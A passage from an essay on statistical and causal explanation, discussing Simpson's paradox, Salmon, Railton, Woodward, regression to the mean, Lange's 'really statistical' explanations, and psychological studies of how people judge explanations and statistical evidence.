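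Sometimes the statistics even seem to point in opposite directions. In *Simpson's paradox*, which takes its name from the statistician Edward Simpson, a regularity in a whole population reverses in every group within it. Suppose that 1,000 patients recover from an illness at these rates:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
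| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Patients who took the drug did worse overall than those who didn't, even though they did better among both the mild cases and the severe cases. This is possible because most of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, who do badly with or without it.

People who take the drug recover less often than people who don't. Suppose this is because doctors mainly give it to severe cases, and nothing else affects both who gets it and who recovers. Half of the 1,000 patients are mild cases and half are severe. If all of them had taken the drug, about 65% would have recovered (the average of 90% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones), compared with 55% if none had. Maria took the drug and did not recover, but since the drug helps, it is probably not why she is still ill.

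Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the top row now contains patients whose blood pressure was normal a week after treatment began, and the second row contains those whose blood pressure was high. Researchers assigned the drug at random, and the drug raises blood pressure. In this case the overall figures are the ones to trust. The drug does some good at any given blood pressure, but it does more harm by moving most patients into the group that does badly. The drug may well be why Maria is still ill.

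Salmon's relevance model would give the same explanation in both cases. It would cite the overall rate of 60%, the different rates in the four groups, and the group Maria belongs to. To find out whether the drug explains her illness, we also need to know whether the factor that divides the rows influenced who took the drug or was an effect of taking it.

### Processes, chances and interventions

By 1984 Salmon had given up the idea that statistical relevance explains anything by itself. Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* describes Salmon's new view, on which explaining usually has two stages. We first collect the relevant statistics, then give a causal account of why they hold. Only the causal account explains, while the statistics are evidence for it.

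On this *causal-mechanical* view, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A shadow is not a causal process, because a change made to its shape at one point does not last as the shadow moves on. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both come away with dents.

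Requiring a causal process to connect cause and effect rules out the barometer as an explanation of the storm, since no process runs from the needle to the clouds. But this requirement does not tell us which features of a process explain the effect. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, it passes on both momentum and a chalk mark, and only the momentum explains where the ball goes. When John Jones takes birth-control pills, they dissolve in his stomach and enter his blood. This is a causal process, but it doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant. In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs both connecting processes and statistical relevance.

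Woodward also objected that we often explain things without tracing the processes in any detail. Physicists explain how a gas behaves as a whole using general assumptions about how fast its molecules move and how they collide, without following each molecule. Salmon's view does not make clear how much of the underlying detail we may leave out.

Peter Railton approached the problem through chance. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon credits him with the observation that Hempel had combined the idea that a law covers the event with the idea that we should have expected it. An event can fit the first idea without fitting the second. The decay of a particular uranium atom falls under a law, but nobody should have expected it. Hempel gave up on explaining such events because he still required that they be expected. Railton dropped that requirement and kept the one that a law cover the event.

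Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, imagines a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's model, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. The model also doesn't let us explain why it stopped at any particular red stop, because the chance of that was also one in a hundred, even though the wheel had to stop somewhere. Railton concludes that we should explain probable and improbable outcomes in the same way.

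His own example is a uranium nucleus that emits an alpha particle. The explanation has these steps:

1. Quantum theory describes how an alpha particle can escape through the barrier around the nucleus.
2. From this theory we derive a law: every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle within a time t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238, as long as no outside radiation interferes.
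3. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation interfered, so it had that probability.
4. It did emit an alpha particle.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because whether the event happened was a matter of chance, so Railton adds it as a note. Someone could object that the argument explains only why the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying. Railton replies that nothing else is left to explain. If we could say why this nucleus had to decay when it did, the decay would not have been a matter of chance.

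He also doesn't need maximal specificity. If two kinds of uranium nuclei have different chances of decaying, a law that gives them all the same chance is false, whether or not anyone knows it.

About 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis get swollen glands. The disease may have a 99% chance of causing swelling in each patient, or it may always cause swelling except in the 1% of people who have some unknown condition that prevents it. If the second is true, the 99% figure summarises what has happened rather than stating a law, and Railton thinks it can't explain any patient's swelling. The figures for late trains and exam marks are almost certainly summaries too. According to Railton, Hempel came to agree that his statistical model applies only to processes that really are a matter of chance. In that case, it may not apply even to penicillin.

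Railton wanted explanations to include a mechanism as well as a law. Falling air pressure explains bad weather better than a falling barometer does, but he found even that explanation unsatisfying without a description of how the pressure changes the weather. This requirement may be too strict. A sailor who learns that the pressure fell knows something about why the storm came, even if he knows no meteorology.

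Woodward's interventionist theory gives a reason to accept the sailor's explanation, because changing the air pressure would change the chance of a storm, even if we don't know how. Wiping the chalk off the billiard ball would not change where it goes, and taking away John Jones's pills would not make him pregnant. The theory also distinguishes a causal chain from a common cause. Making a student sleep better would improve her marks if sleep is a link in the chain, but not if sleep and marks only share a cause.

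The theory does not define causation in terms of anything simpler, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Hempel, and Salmon in his early work, would have seen this as a failure, because they wanted to explain causal ideas using laws or statistics. But the examples of sleep and blood pressure suggest that causal ideas cannot be fully explained that way.

The test also shows how little we can learn about a single case from a high probability. In the penicillin figures, 90% of the patients with a non-resistant strain recovered quickly if they took the drug, and 20% did without it. Suppose that the two groups were otherwise alike and that penicillin never prevents a quick recovery. Then out of every 90 patients who took penicillin and recovered quickly, 20 would have recovered quickly anyway, and the drug made the difference for the other 70. So the chance that penicillin made the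 difference for any one of the 90 is about 78%. For vitamin C and colds, that chance is zero, though the probability of recovery may be higher than 90%.

### Three ways to explain a regularity

On Salmon's later view, we explain a generalisation by describing what the causal processes behind its instances have in common. But those processes may have nothing important in common, as with the forty unrelated train delays. So what we can infer from the generalisation about a single case depends on why it holds.

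At a certain school, every pupil who plays no instrument is good at mathematics, but only half of the musicians are. Ben plays no instrument and is good at mathematics. Here are three possible explanations of the pattern.

The pupils may share a *mechanism*. Perhaps those who don't play an instrument spend the time on mathematics instead, and the practice makes them good at it. If this happened with Ben, playing no instrument is part of the reason he is good at mathematics. He would probably be worse at it if he had taken up the violin.

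Or there may be a *common cause*. Some parents think music is a waste of time, so they pay for a mathematics tutor instead of music lessons. If Ben's parents did this, his tutor explains his ability. His not playing an instrument is only a sign that he has a tutor, as the barometer reading is a sign of low pressure. If he took up the violin and kept the tutor, he could be just as good at mathematics.

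A common cause can also be a single event that produces many cases. Salmon's example is food poisoning among people who went to the same picnic. If a bad potato salad made most of the guests ill, throwing it away before lunch would have prevented all of those illnesses. With a shared mechanism, by contrast, we would have to intervene in each case separately, since Ben's hours of practice don't help anyone else.

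The pattern may also come from the *selection* of the pupils. Suppose that 1,000 children apply to the school. Half of them play an instrument and half are good at mathematics, and the two abilities are unrelated. The school admits everyone who has at least one of them:

| | Good at mathematics | Not good at mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plays an instrument | 250 admitted | 250 admitted |
| Plays no instrument | 250 admitted | 250 rejected |

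Every non-musician at the school is good at mathematics, compared with half of the musicians, although there was no such difference among the applicants. Holding a common cause fixed makes a correlation disappear, but here, looking only at the children who got in has created one. Learning the violin would not make Ben any worse at mathematics. The admissions policy explains why nobody at the school lacks both abilities, but it doesn't explain why Ben is good at mathematics, just as picking red balls from a mixed box doesn't explain why they are red.

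Each explanation fits the figures from inside the school, but an inspector could tell them apart by gathering more evidence. If selection is responsible, musicians and non-musicians will be equally good at mathematics once the inspector counts the rejected applicants too. If tutors are responsible, the difference will disappear among pupils who have had the same amount of tutoring. If the way pupils spend their time is responsible, giving violin lessons to some non-musicians at random should make them worse at mathematics.

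## Statistical facts that explain without naming causes

Selecting people by a measurement can also make it look as if something has happened to them. Suppose a large class sits two exams, each with a mean mark of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely marks spread around the mean) of 10. The correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.6, where 1 would mean that the first mark determined the second exactly and 0 that it did not help predict it. The lecturer selects the students who scored 70 on the first exam and finds that they average only 62 on the second.

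If the relation between the marks is linear, this is what she should have expected:

average second mark = 50 + 0.6 × (first mark − 50).

Students who scored 70 were 20 marks above the mean of 50, and 0.6 × 20 is 12, so they now average 62. By the same formula, students who scored 30 now average 38. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The class as a whole has not moved towards the middle, because the marks of the students who scored 70 are now scattered widely around 62, and other students have taken their places at the top.

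The formula also applies in reverse. Students who scored 70 on the *second* exam averaged 62 on the first. If the lecturer attributes her best students' fall in scores to complacency, she will need an opposite trait to explain this rise.

Nothing need have happened between the exams. Suppose each mark is the sum of a student's ability, which stays the same, and luck (such as which topics came up), which is independent from one exam to the next. For the correlation to be 0.6, ability must account for 60% of the variance in marks and luck for 40%. The top students beat the mean by 20 marks, of which on average 12 came from ability and 8 from luck, so on the next exam they beat it by only 12 on average. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* gives the same explanation and adds that high scorers were lucky on average, though not in every case. In a simulation of this kind in Colorado State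 University's *A webR tutorial*, nobody gets any help between a midterm and a final exam, yet each extra mark on the midterm goes with only 0.463 of an extra mark on the final.

People often supply a cause even when a statistical fact already explains the result. OnlineStatBook retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of flight instructors who believed that praise made trainees worse and criticism made them better. They praised unusually good manoeuvres and criticised unusually bad ones, and the next attempt tended to be more ordinary in either case. A school that tutors its weakest students can make the same mistake by crediting the tutor with the whole improvement. If students who scored 30 average 41 after tutoring, 8 of the 11 extra marks would probably have come without it.

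So it seems we can explain the fall from 70 to 62 without naming a cause of anyone's mark. We had to go through every case to explain the forty unrelated train delays, but we could have predicted this fall without knowing anything about the students' lives.

### Really statistical explanations

Marc Lange calls explanations like this *really statistical*. The abstract of his 2013 paper (on PhilArchive) says that such an explanation shows a result to be "mere statistical fallout". Lange does not deny that every mark has causes. But a really statistical explanation differs from a causal one because it explains the result by identifying it as an example of a characteristically statistical phenomenon, such as regression. He thinks this gives us an understanding that no causal explanation of the same result could give.

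In another of Kahneman's examples, the US counties with the highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly small and rural, and so are those with the lowest. To see why, suppose a disease strikes one person in 10,000 each year, wherever they live. In about nine years out of ten, a county of 1,000 people will have no cases. In the other years, its rate will be at least ten times the national rate. A county of a million people will have roughly 100 cases every year, so its rate will stay close to the national one.

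Roski argued in 2021 that supposed explanations of this kind are either causal or not explanations. He could cite Kahneman, who wrote that there is nothing to explain about the extreme cancer rates in small counties. Someone who asks why small counties have these rates probably assumes that living in one affects the risk of cancer, and the statistics show that this is wrong. *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (Lange 2022) replies that the statistics do answer the question, and that Roski misread Kahneman, who meant only that the explanation is not causal.

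Lange seems to have the better argument. Asking what it is about rural life that causes these rates rests on a false assumption, but we can ask why the extreme rates occur mostly in small counties without assuming anything false, because the pattern does depend on county size. If the government merged a thousand small counties into one, the extreme rates would disappear, though nobody's health would have changed. Size affects the rates arithmetically, by determining how many people we average over.

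Birch (2008), in *“Because” without “Cause”*, defends non-causal explanation with everyday cases, including one about spinning sticks. Peter Lipton had used a similar case: if we throw a bundle of sticks into the air and photograph them, more will be close to horizontal than close to vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. About 71% of the directions in which a stick can point are closer to horizontal than to vertical. On Birch's account, we answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?" with a statistical argument like Hempel's and some plausible assumptions. Here we assume that the throw favours no direction, which is an assumption about causes, even if only about the absence of a certain kind of cause.

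### Galton's heights

People first noticed regression as a puzzle about heredity. Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are usually less exceptional than their parents. Yet the distribution of heights in the whole population stays much the same from one generation to the next. In 1877, Francis Galton wondered why. He imagined 100 giants and 100 men of medium height, with the medium men more fertile and better able to survive hardship. Galton believed that the proportions stayed the same in the next generation, although one would expect fewer giants.

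Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, contrast Galton with Adolphe Quetelet, whose data Galton borrowed. Quetelet used statistics to look for causes. When censuses of more than 14 million people showed that more boys than girls were born, he compared the averages of different groups and settled on the ages of men and women as the cause. Galton, on their reading, did not need to find causes. He assumed that heights follow the bell-shaped normal curve and deduced that the next generation's heights would follow the same curve. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, they call this a *statistically autonomous* explanation.

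Ariew and colleagues compare explaining something by statistical facts alone with explaining the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The molecules could have taken countless other paths and produced the same pressure. A statistical explanation shows this, but a list of their actual paths would not. Ariew and colleagues accept that there is also a causal explanation, but think that neither reduces to the other.

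One objection is that deducing something is not enough to explain it, as Hempel's critics showed. Ariew and colleagues answer that a statistical explanation also shows how the pattern would have differed if the population had had different statistical properties. In the exam case, the top students would have averaged 68 with a correlation of 0.9 and 50 with a correlation of zero. This is a good answer, because John Jones's birth-control pills make no such difference to whether he gets pregnant.

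But their account of Galton relies too heavily on the normal curve. Suppose heights behaved like the exam marks, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 100. Children would keep 0.6 of their parents' distance from the mean, which would contribute 0.36 × 100 = 36 to the variance of the next generation. The total would be 100 again only if children's heights also scattered around the values predicted from their parents' heights, with a variance of 64. If the scatter had a variance of 49, the total would fall to 85 and the population would become more uniform. So a normal curve in one generation does not guarantee the same curve in the next. We also need to know how heredity works, or at least how much it makes children vary.

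Stephen Stigler has argued that regression, as a purely mathematical phenomenon, solved a problem that heredity posed for Darwin's theory. In *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem with heredity?*, Krashniak and Lamm (2017) question whether it did. Ariew later published a modified account of statistically autonomous explanation with Travis Holmes.

### Leaving causes out on purpose

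Sometimes people know of relevant causes and choose to leave them out. Matthen, in *Drift and “Statistically Abstractive Explanation”*, imagines an economist who studies how much demand falls when prices rise. She finds that the drop depends on whether the goods are staples or luxuries, and on whether the buyers are businesses. She also finds that some customers will tolerate a higher price if the price tag is a certain colour and lit in a certain way. The tag's colour and lighting affect sales, but they have nothing to do with the sort of transaction she wants to understand, so she averages over them.

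Her theory can now predict sales only with some probability because of what she left out, even if nothing in the shops happens by chance. Matthen thinks that biologists do something similar when they say that a trait spread because of *drift*, meaning chance departures from what natural selection would lead us to expect. Suppose birds hunt moths in a forest of mostly dark trees. Dark moths are harder to see, so they should do better. But if many of them happen to land on the few pale trees, pale moths may replace them, and this is more likely in a small population than in a large one.

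Some writers treat drift as a force that grows stronger as populations get smaller, which Matthen finds very odd. If a parasite wipes out five of ten plant species, Stephen Jay Gould would say that drift was strong because there were only ten species. But the parasite attacked millions of individual plants, and drift should be weak in a population of that size. No physical force acts differently on a whole than on all of its parts together. Matthen concludes that drift is not a cause of evolution, since it only reflects which causes the theory ignores.

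Luck plays the same part in the exam example. The 8 marks that the top students lost had come from a good night's sleep, a convenient choice of topics or a correct guess, and "luck" is a name for all of these. But Matthen's examples are less of a threat to the generalisation claim than regression is. His economist leaves out the colour of the price tags but still explains sales by the price, which is a cause.

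### Whether regression assumes causes after all

A defender of causal explanation can argue that explanations by regression to the mean rely on causes without naming them. The correlation between the exams is below 1 because some causes of a student's mark persist from one exam to the next and others do not. On this view, the lecturer who mentions the correlation is giving a causal explanation in shorthand.

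Causes do determine the size of the fall. Suppose the lecturer makes both exams longer, which halves the variance due to luck and leaves the variance due to ability unchanged. Ability then accounts for 60 parts in 80 of the variance, so the correlation rises to 0.75, and students who score 70 on the first exam average 65 on the second instead of 62. By the interventionist test, exam length is a cause of how far the top students fall.

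But very different causes could have produced the same numbers. Perhaps luck plays no part and the exams measure knowledge perfectly, but some students forget a lot between the exams and others catch up. If the correlation is still 0.6, the top students will still average 62. Something did happen between the exams in this version, so regression does not rule that out. It shows only that the top students' fall is not, by itself, evidence that something happened. The explanation that "some causes persist and others do not" fits both versions only because it is so vague.

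Rolling a red, a blue and a green die gives an example with very simple causes. The first total is red plus blue, and the second is red plus green. Whenever the first total is 12, the red die shows 6, and since the green die averages 3.5, the second total averages 9.5. The first total does not affect the second, and no force pulls the second total down. Once we know that both totals include the red die, the rest is addition, provided the green die is independent of the other two. If a hidden magnet made the green die match the blue one, the second total would be 12 as well. So this explanation makes an assumption about causes too, but only that a certain one is missing.

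The statistician Gelman (2018) goes further and says that in the case of parents' and children's heights, causality "doesn't really come in at all". This is too strong as a claim about heights, since children inherit their parents' genes, but it is more plausible as a claim about regression to the mean. Very tall children also have parents who are, on average, less exceptionally tall, even though children don't affect how tall their parents grew.

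Callahan (2013) objects that regression restates the pattern and so explains nothing. This is right if "regression" just means that high scorers usually do worse next time. The objection also raises a problem for citing the correlation. If the lecturer calculated the 0.6 from these same marks, the top students' fall helped make it 0.6, and she comes close to using the fall to explain itself. She avoids this only if the correlation describes how exams like these tend to turn out, as it might if it had been 0.6 for years, and doesn't just summarise this year's results. Presumably the exams have that tendency because of what causes students' marks.

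Lange has argued that the facts regression explains could in principle also have a causal explanation, made up of all the individual causal histories. If we explained why each of the top students got the marks they did, the average of 62 would follow. Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, thinks this misunderstands what makes regression explanations autonomous. He holds that details about causal histories cannot deepen these explanations at all, even though the facts they explain are part of the causal world. Ariew, Rohwer and Rice (2017), in *Galton, reversion and the quincunx*, similarly complain that a preoccupation with causes pervades even discussions of non-causal explanation, and they use Lange's discussion as their example.

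Witteveen also says that Hacking and Ariew's group fail to identify what this autonomy consists in or what distinguishes regression from other explanations. The comparison with gases seems to support him, because facts about how molecules collide do deepen our understanding of pressure.

Lange and Witteveen may have different questions in mind. The thirty histories would explain why Anna, Ben and the others averaged 62. But they would read like a string of coincidences, and we could read them all without noticing that almost any group picked for its high marks would have fallen too. Witteveen is right that the histories don't help explain why high scorers as a group fall back, though they might help explain why the correlation is 0.6.

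### The group's average and one student's drop

Priya scored 70 on the first exam and 60 on the second. If she asks why she did worse, can the lecturer answer "regression to the mean"?

Assuming the marks follow a normal curve, about 84% of students who score 70 do worse the next time. On Hempel's view, this might be probable enough to explain Priya's drop. But the other 16% do at least as well as before, despite the same first mark and the same correlation. In *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, Woodward (2025) defends the principle, which Salmon rejected, that the same circumstances cannot explain one outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another. If the principle is right, regression does not explain why Priya did worse, because it would explain equally well why her friend did better.

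Priya may not have been lucky on the first exam. If her ability is worth 70 marks, she should have expected another 70, and her 60 is due to bad luck on the second exam. The 62 is an average over everyone who scored 70. Some of them are better than their mark, but more are worse. To explain Priya's own drop, we need to know what was different for her, such as a topic she had not revised. Lange accepts this limit, since he holds that only collective facts have really statistical explanations.

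Woodward would limit what regression explains even further. He thinks that statistical theories explain probabilities and expected values but never what actually happens, whether in one case or many. If 25 students score 70, the chance that they will average 70 or more on the second exam is less than one in a million. For Woodward, regression explains why their average was almost certain to fall, but not why it fell. Similarly, he says that physics explains why an ice cube in warm water was overwhelmingly likely to melt, but that we should not claim this high probability explains why it melted.

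This view is hard to accept for large groups, where the expected and actual averages hardly differ. But even if we accept it, regression explains why the expected average is 62 and not 70, without naming a cause of anyone's mark.

The generalisation claim therefore holds for single cases like Priya's, but not for every fact about a group. Selecting a group for its extreme results, together with an imperfect correlation between two measurements, can explain why the group's average changes between them. The explanation need not name the causes of the individual results, provided that the correlation does more than summarise the results we want to explain.

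## What people accept as an explanation: frequencies, kinds and mechanisms

Even if a frequency cannot explain a single case, people might still accept one as an explanation. In the early 1990s, the usual theory in psychology was that people look for causes much as a statistician would, by checking what an event tends to occur with. Suppose Kim had a traffic accident last night. On this theory, if Kim often has accidents and nobody else had one last night, people should attribute the accident to something about Kim. If many other drivers crashed too, they should attribute it to something about the night. Psychologists call this kind of information *covariation*.

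Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) tested the theory in *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*. They described events such as Kim's accident and let participants ask any questions they wanted before explaining each event. Participants usually asked things like whether Kim was drunk or the road was icy, rather than whether Kim has more accidents than other people. They were asking about a *mechanism*, the process by which a cause produces its effect.

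This result is ambiguous, because the participants may have been relying on covariation too. It only makes sense to ask whether Kim was drunk if you already know that drunk drivers crash more often, so they may have known this and asked only for the fact about Kim that they were missing.

*Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes another of the 1995 experiments, which partly addresses this worry. One group of participants read sentences like "John does not know how to drive" and judged how strong a covariation each one implied. A new group then explained John's accident after reading either that sentence or one that directly stated an equally strong covariation, that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. They were much more inclined to attribute the accident to John when they knew the mechanism. Like the passenger's remark about late trains, the covariation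 alone doesn't give the reason for the pattern.

In *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction*, Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon (1994) asked 31 students at the University of Michigan to rate, from 1 to 7, how probable it was that a statement gave at least part of the actual explanation of an event. Statements of a mechanism, such as that Kim is near-sighted and tends not to wear her glasses while driving, averaged 4.80, compared with 3.34 for statements of covariation.

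The students also rated pairs of statements. Adding a second mechanism, such as a slick road, raised the average rating to 5.22, while adding a second covariation left it at 3.33. But two things can't be more probable together than either is alone, so the students who rated the pair of mechanisms higher made a mistake about probability. The researchers think that people imagine how the accident would happen and judge how plausible the story is. A driver without her glasses on a slick road makes a better story than either detail alone. If the researchers are right, people who call an explanation probable partly mean that they can picture it.

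People do take notice of frequencies, and according to Johnson and Ahn, they take more notice when they can think of a mechanism. For example, learning that severed brake lines and crashes go together does more to convince people that one causes the other than learning that flat tyres and cars that won't start go together.

Johnson and Ahn also mention a medical trial in which covering warts with duct tape got rid of 85% of them, compared with 60% for freezing. They suspect that many people would doubt this until they heard that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response that clears the virus. A well-run trial can show that the tape is a cause without showing how it works, so someone who still wants the mechanism is asking for more than a cause, as Railton did.

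### "Because he is a dog"

People accept some answers that mention no mechanism. If a child asks why Fido has four legs, a parent may say "because he is a dog". Psychologists call this a *formal explanation*, which explains a thing's property by saying what kind of thing it is. The parent's answer looks like a problem for the generalisation claim, because it seems to say little more than that dogs generally have four legs.

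But people don't accept a thing's kind as an explanation of every common property. Many dogs wear collars, yet "because he is a dog" is a strange explanation of why Fido wears one. *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) concludes from six experiments that people connect kinds with properties in two ways. A connection is *principled* if people think that a thing has the property because it is that kind of thing, as with dogs and four legs. It is *statistical* if people think only that many things of that kind have the property, as with dogs and being brown.

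Cars are a better example than dogs, because most cars have four wheels and most have radios. Far fewer dogs are brown than have four legs, so the dog example alone might suggest that frequency makes the difference. People will happily say both "Cars have four wheels" and "Cars have radios", but they find it odd to say that a car has a radio because it is a car, or that cars are *supposed* to have radios. Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, argue that principled connections differ from both causal and statistical ones. Children as young as four distinguish principled from statistical connections about as much as adults do.

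Frequency doesn't determine what people think a thing is for, either. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, point out that people park cars as often as they drive them, yet "Cars are for parking" seems false.

Evidence from familiar kinds leaves some doubt about this, because people know more about dogs and cars than how common their features are. Haward (2021), in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, therefore used invented kinds. Participants who were told only that "almost all blicks have fur" accepted that blicks have fur, but did not treat fur as something blicks have by virtue of being blicks. So learning that a feature is very common in a kind is not enough to make people see a principled connection between the two.

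The psychologists Susan Gelman, Andrei Cimpian and Steven Roberts argued in 2018 that "because he is a dog" is a placeholder for an *inherent* explanation, one that cites something about the dog itself. The parent may not know how a puppy grows legs, but assumes that something inside dogs is responsible. If that is right, formal explanations fit the generalisation claim well, because people accept them on the assumption that they refer to a cause, even though nobody has said what it is.

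*Are formal explanations mere placeholders or pointers?* (2023) reports four experiments that count against part of this view. They compared formal explanations with plain tautologies, and with answers that clearly stand in for an inherent explanation without giving one (something like "because of what is inside him"). Participants did not treat formal explanations as tautologies. Formal explanations also suited a narrower range of properties than the inherent placeholders did, but applied to more sorts of thing. The paper concludes that formal explanations explain something in their own right, and sometimes also stand in for a hidden cause.

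Other evidence suggests that people don't always have an inner cause in mind. When children hear general statements about a social group, they assume the group's properties are not accidental. But four- and five-year-olds may attribute those properties to how the group's members are brought up. *Tautological formal explanations* mentions another view, that such answers signal that the community knows the explanation even if the speaker doesn't.

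If formal explanations do explain by themselves, people accept some explanations that give no cause, so we can't say that they always want one. The radio and collar examples still support the generalisation claim as a claim about people, because when people know only that a property is common in a group, they don't think that belonging to the group explains the property.

### Naked statistical evidence

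A frequency that doesn't explain an event can still be good evidence about what happened. Suppose a bus hits a pedestrian on a route where the Blue Bus company runs 80 buses and the Red Bus company runs 20. The only witness could not tell which company's bus it was. Without other evidence, the probability that it was a Blue Bus is 80%. In a civil case, the pedestrian normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, so 80% would seem to be enough.

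In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells showed that people are reluctant to find a company liable on evidence like this, which lawyers call *naked* statistical evidence. They are more willing to do so on evidence that identifies the company and is right 80% of the time, such as the word of a fairly reliable witness. Yet they judge the company about equally likely to be responsible in both cases. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé named this the Wells effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). Later experiments with the Blue Bus company found the same gap between probability and verdict.

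Wells proposed that people want evidence that would be false if the company were innocent. If the bus was really red, a witness who said it was blue was mistaken, but it is still true that 80 of the 100 buses are blue. Niedermeier and colleagues favoured an explanation based on what people can easily imagine. People can easily picture one of the 20 red buses hitting the pedestrian, but if a witness said the bus was blue, they also have to imagine the witness being wrong.

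A post on the Oxford University Press blog argues that if we trust a witness and the bus turns out to be red, we expect some reason for the error, such as bad light or a lie. If we trust the count of buses and turn out to be wrong, we made a bet and lost, and there is "nothing more to it". All three explanations fit the bus case, so it is hard to tell from that case alone which of them describes how jurors think.

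The Wells effect supports the generalisation claim only indirectly. Nobody offers the number of blue buses as an explanation of the crash, and a juror who won't hold the company liable is not judging an explanation. But the effect shows that people can fully accept a probability and still think that something is missing. The ratings of Kim's accident could not show this, because people there also rated the mechanisms as more probable. The missing element seems to be some sort of causal connection. Someone explaining an event wants to know what caused it, while a juror wants evidence partly caused by the event, such as a witness's memory of a blue bus.

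It is disputed whether jurors *should* want this. In 100 cases like this one, a court would be right about 80 times if it always held Blue Bus liable and about 20 times if it never did. Ross defends finding companies liable in such cases and calls this position "heretical" among philosophers. Courts already rely on DNA evidence, which also comes with a statistical estimate, although the chance of error is usually far smaller than one in five.

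### How causes guide generalising

People also use causes to decide how far a pattern extends. Johnson and Ahn describe a study by Steven Sloman in which participants who read that Hyundais have tariffs applied to them found it very convincing that Porsches do too. Hyundais have tariffs because they are foreign cars in the United States, and so are Porsches. But when participants read that people aged 25 and under usually buy Hyundais, they thought it *less* likely that the same is true of Porsches than if they had read nothing about Hyundais. Young people presumably buy Hyundais because they are cheap, and Porsches are not. If people generalised just by adding up cases, a fact about Hyundais would not have counted against the same claim about Porsches.

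The same thing happens when people reason about one person. Suppose they know that Lisa smokes. They think her lungs are more likely to be impaired if they hear that she also has damaged blood vessels, but not if they hear that she is short of money. People seem to assume that smoking harms both lungs and blood vessels by damaging cells, so the state of her blood vessels is evidence of how much damage there has been, while her lack of money is not. If they assumed only that smoking causes all three problems, knowing that she smokes should screen the problems off from each other, and neither fact should affect their judgement about her lungs.

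A more ambitious idea is that generalising is itself a way of explaining. This is the psychological counterpart of Harman's inference to the best explanation. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) call it the *abductive* account. In *Argument Scope in Inductive Reasoning*, they looked for signs that people judge generalisations the way they judge explanations.

In their first experiment, 194 people online read that studies had found "T-A enzymes" in rainbow trout and brown trout, and rated how likely it was that fish in general have them. They rated similar claims about other things too. The average rating was 5.81 out of 10. It rose to 6.84 when people were told that clownfish had the enzymes too, and fell to 2.91 when they were told that clownfish did not. It also fell, to 5.29, when they were told that the results for clownfish had not yet come back from the lab.

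The large drop for a fish without the enzyme is weak evidence for the abductive account. If "Fish have T-A enzymes" means that all fish have them, one exception refutes it, while one more supporting case adds very little support. The drop for a missing lab result is stronger evidence, because a missing result gives no reason to change one's mind, but other studies have found that people rate an explanation lower when it makes a prediction that nobody has checked. This drop was small, about half a point, but it was nearly a full point in a second experiment, in which 188 people rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

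These results suggest that people use some of the same habits for generalising and for explaining. They don't show that people need to see a cause before they generalise, since nobody told the participants why trout have the enzyme.

In the second experiment, some properties were meant to be essential to a group, such as a certain kind of lawyer having a certain personality, and others accidental, such as those lawyers using a certain type of office software. The distinction made almost no difference to the ratings, although one might expect people to generalise more cautiously about software. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated even the accidental properties as part of what it is to belong to the group.

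### Filling in the wrong cause

Similarly, people explain many everyday patterns by the inherent features of the things involved, according to *The inherence heuristic* (Cimpian and Salomon, 2014). For example, they may say that people drink orange juice at breakfast because the smell is refreshing and helps them wake up. Cimpian and Salomon attribute the custom largely to a huge advertising campaign by California's fruit growers, who had too much citrus fruit to sell in the early twentieth century. Pink can also seem a naturally feminine colour, although in 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* recommended blue for girls and pink for boys.

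Cimpian and Salomon think that people reach such explanations in a few quick steps. Someone who wonders about orange juice and breakfast first recalls facts about those two things, because she is already thinking about them. The facts that come to mind most easily are about what the things themselves are like. In Tworek and Cimpian's example, people think of how roses look and smell before they think of florists selling them all year. The person wondering about orange juice then builds an explanation from the facts she has recalled. It leaves out an old advertising campaign, either because she has never heard of the campaign or because it didn't come to mind in time.

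*The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* (Renoux, Goudeau and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered replication of an earlier study, with a larger sample of 306 French children aged about five and a half. The researchers told the children that a teacher calls on one pupil more often than the others, and asked why. Some children gave an inherent reason, such as that the pupil is intelligent, and others an outside one, such as that the teacher likes the pupil. The published statistics imply that 175 children gave inherent reasons and 28 gave outside ones. They also imply that when asked why one pupil talks for longer than the others, 218 gave inherent reasons and 14 gave outside ones. A second study found the same tendency when children explained why some pupils do better at school.

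These figures show a strong preference, but they don't show that the children were wrong. The pupil in the story was fictional, and teachers may well call on children who know the answer.

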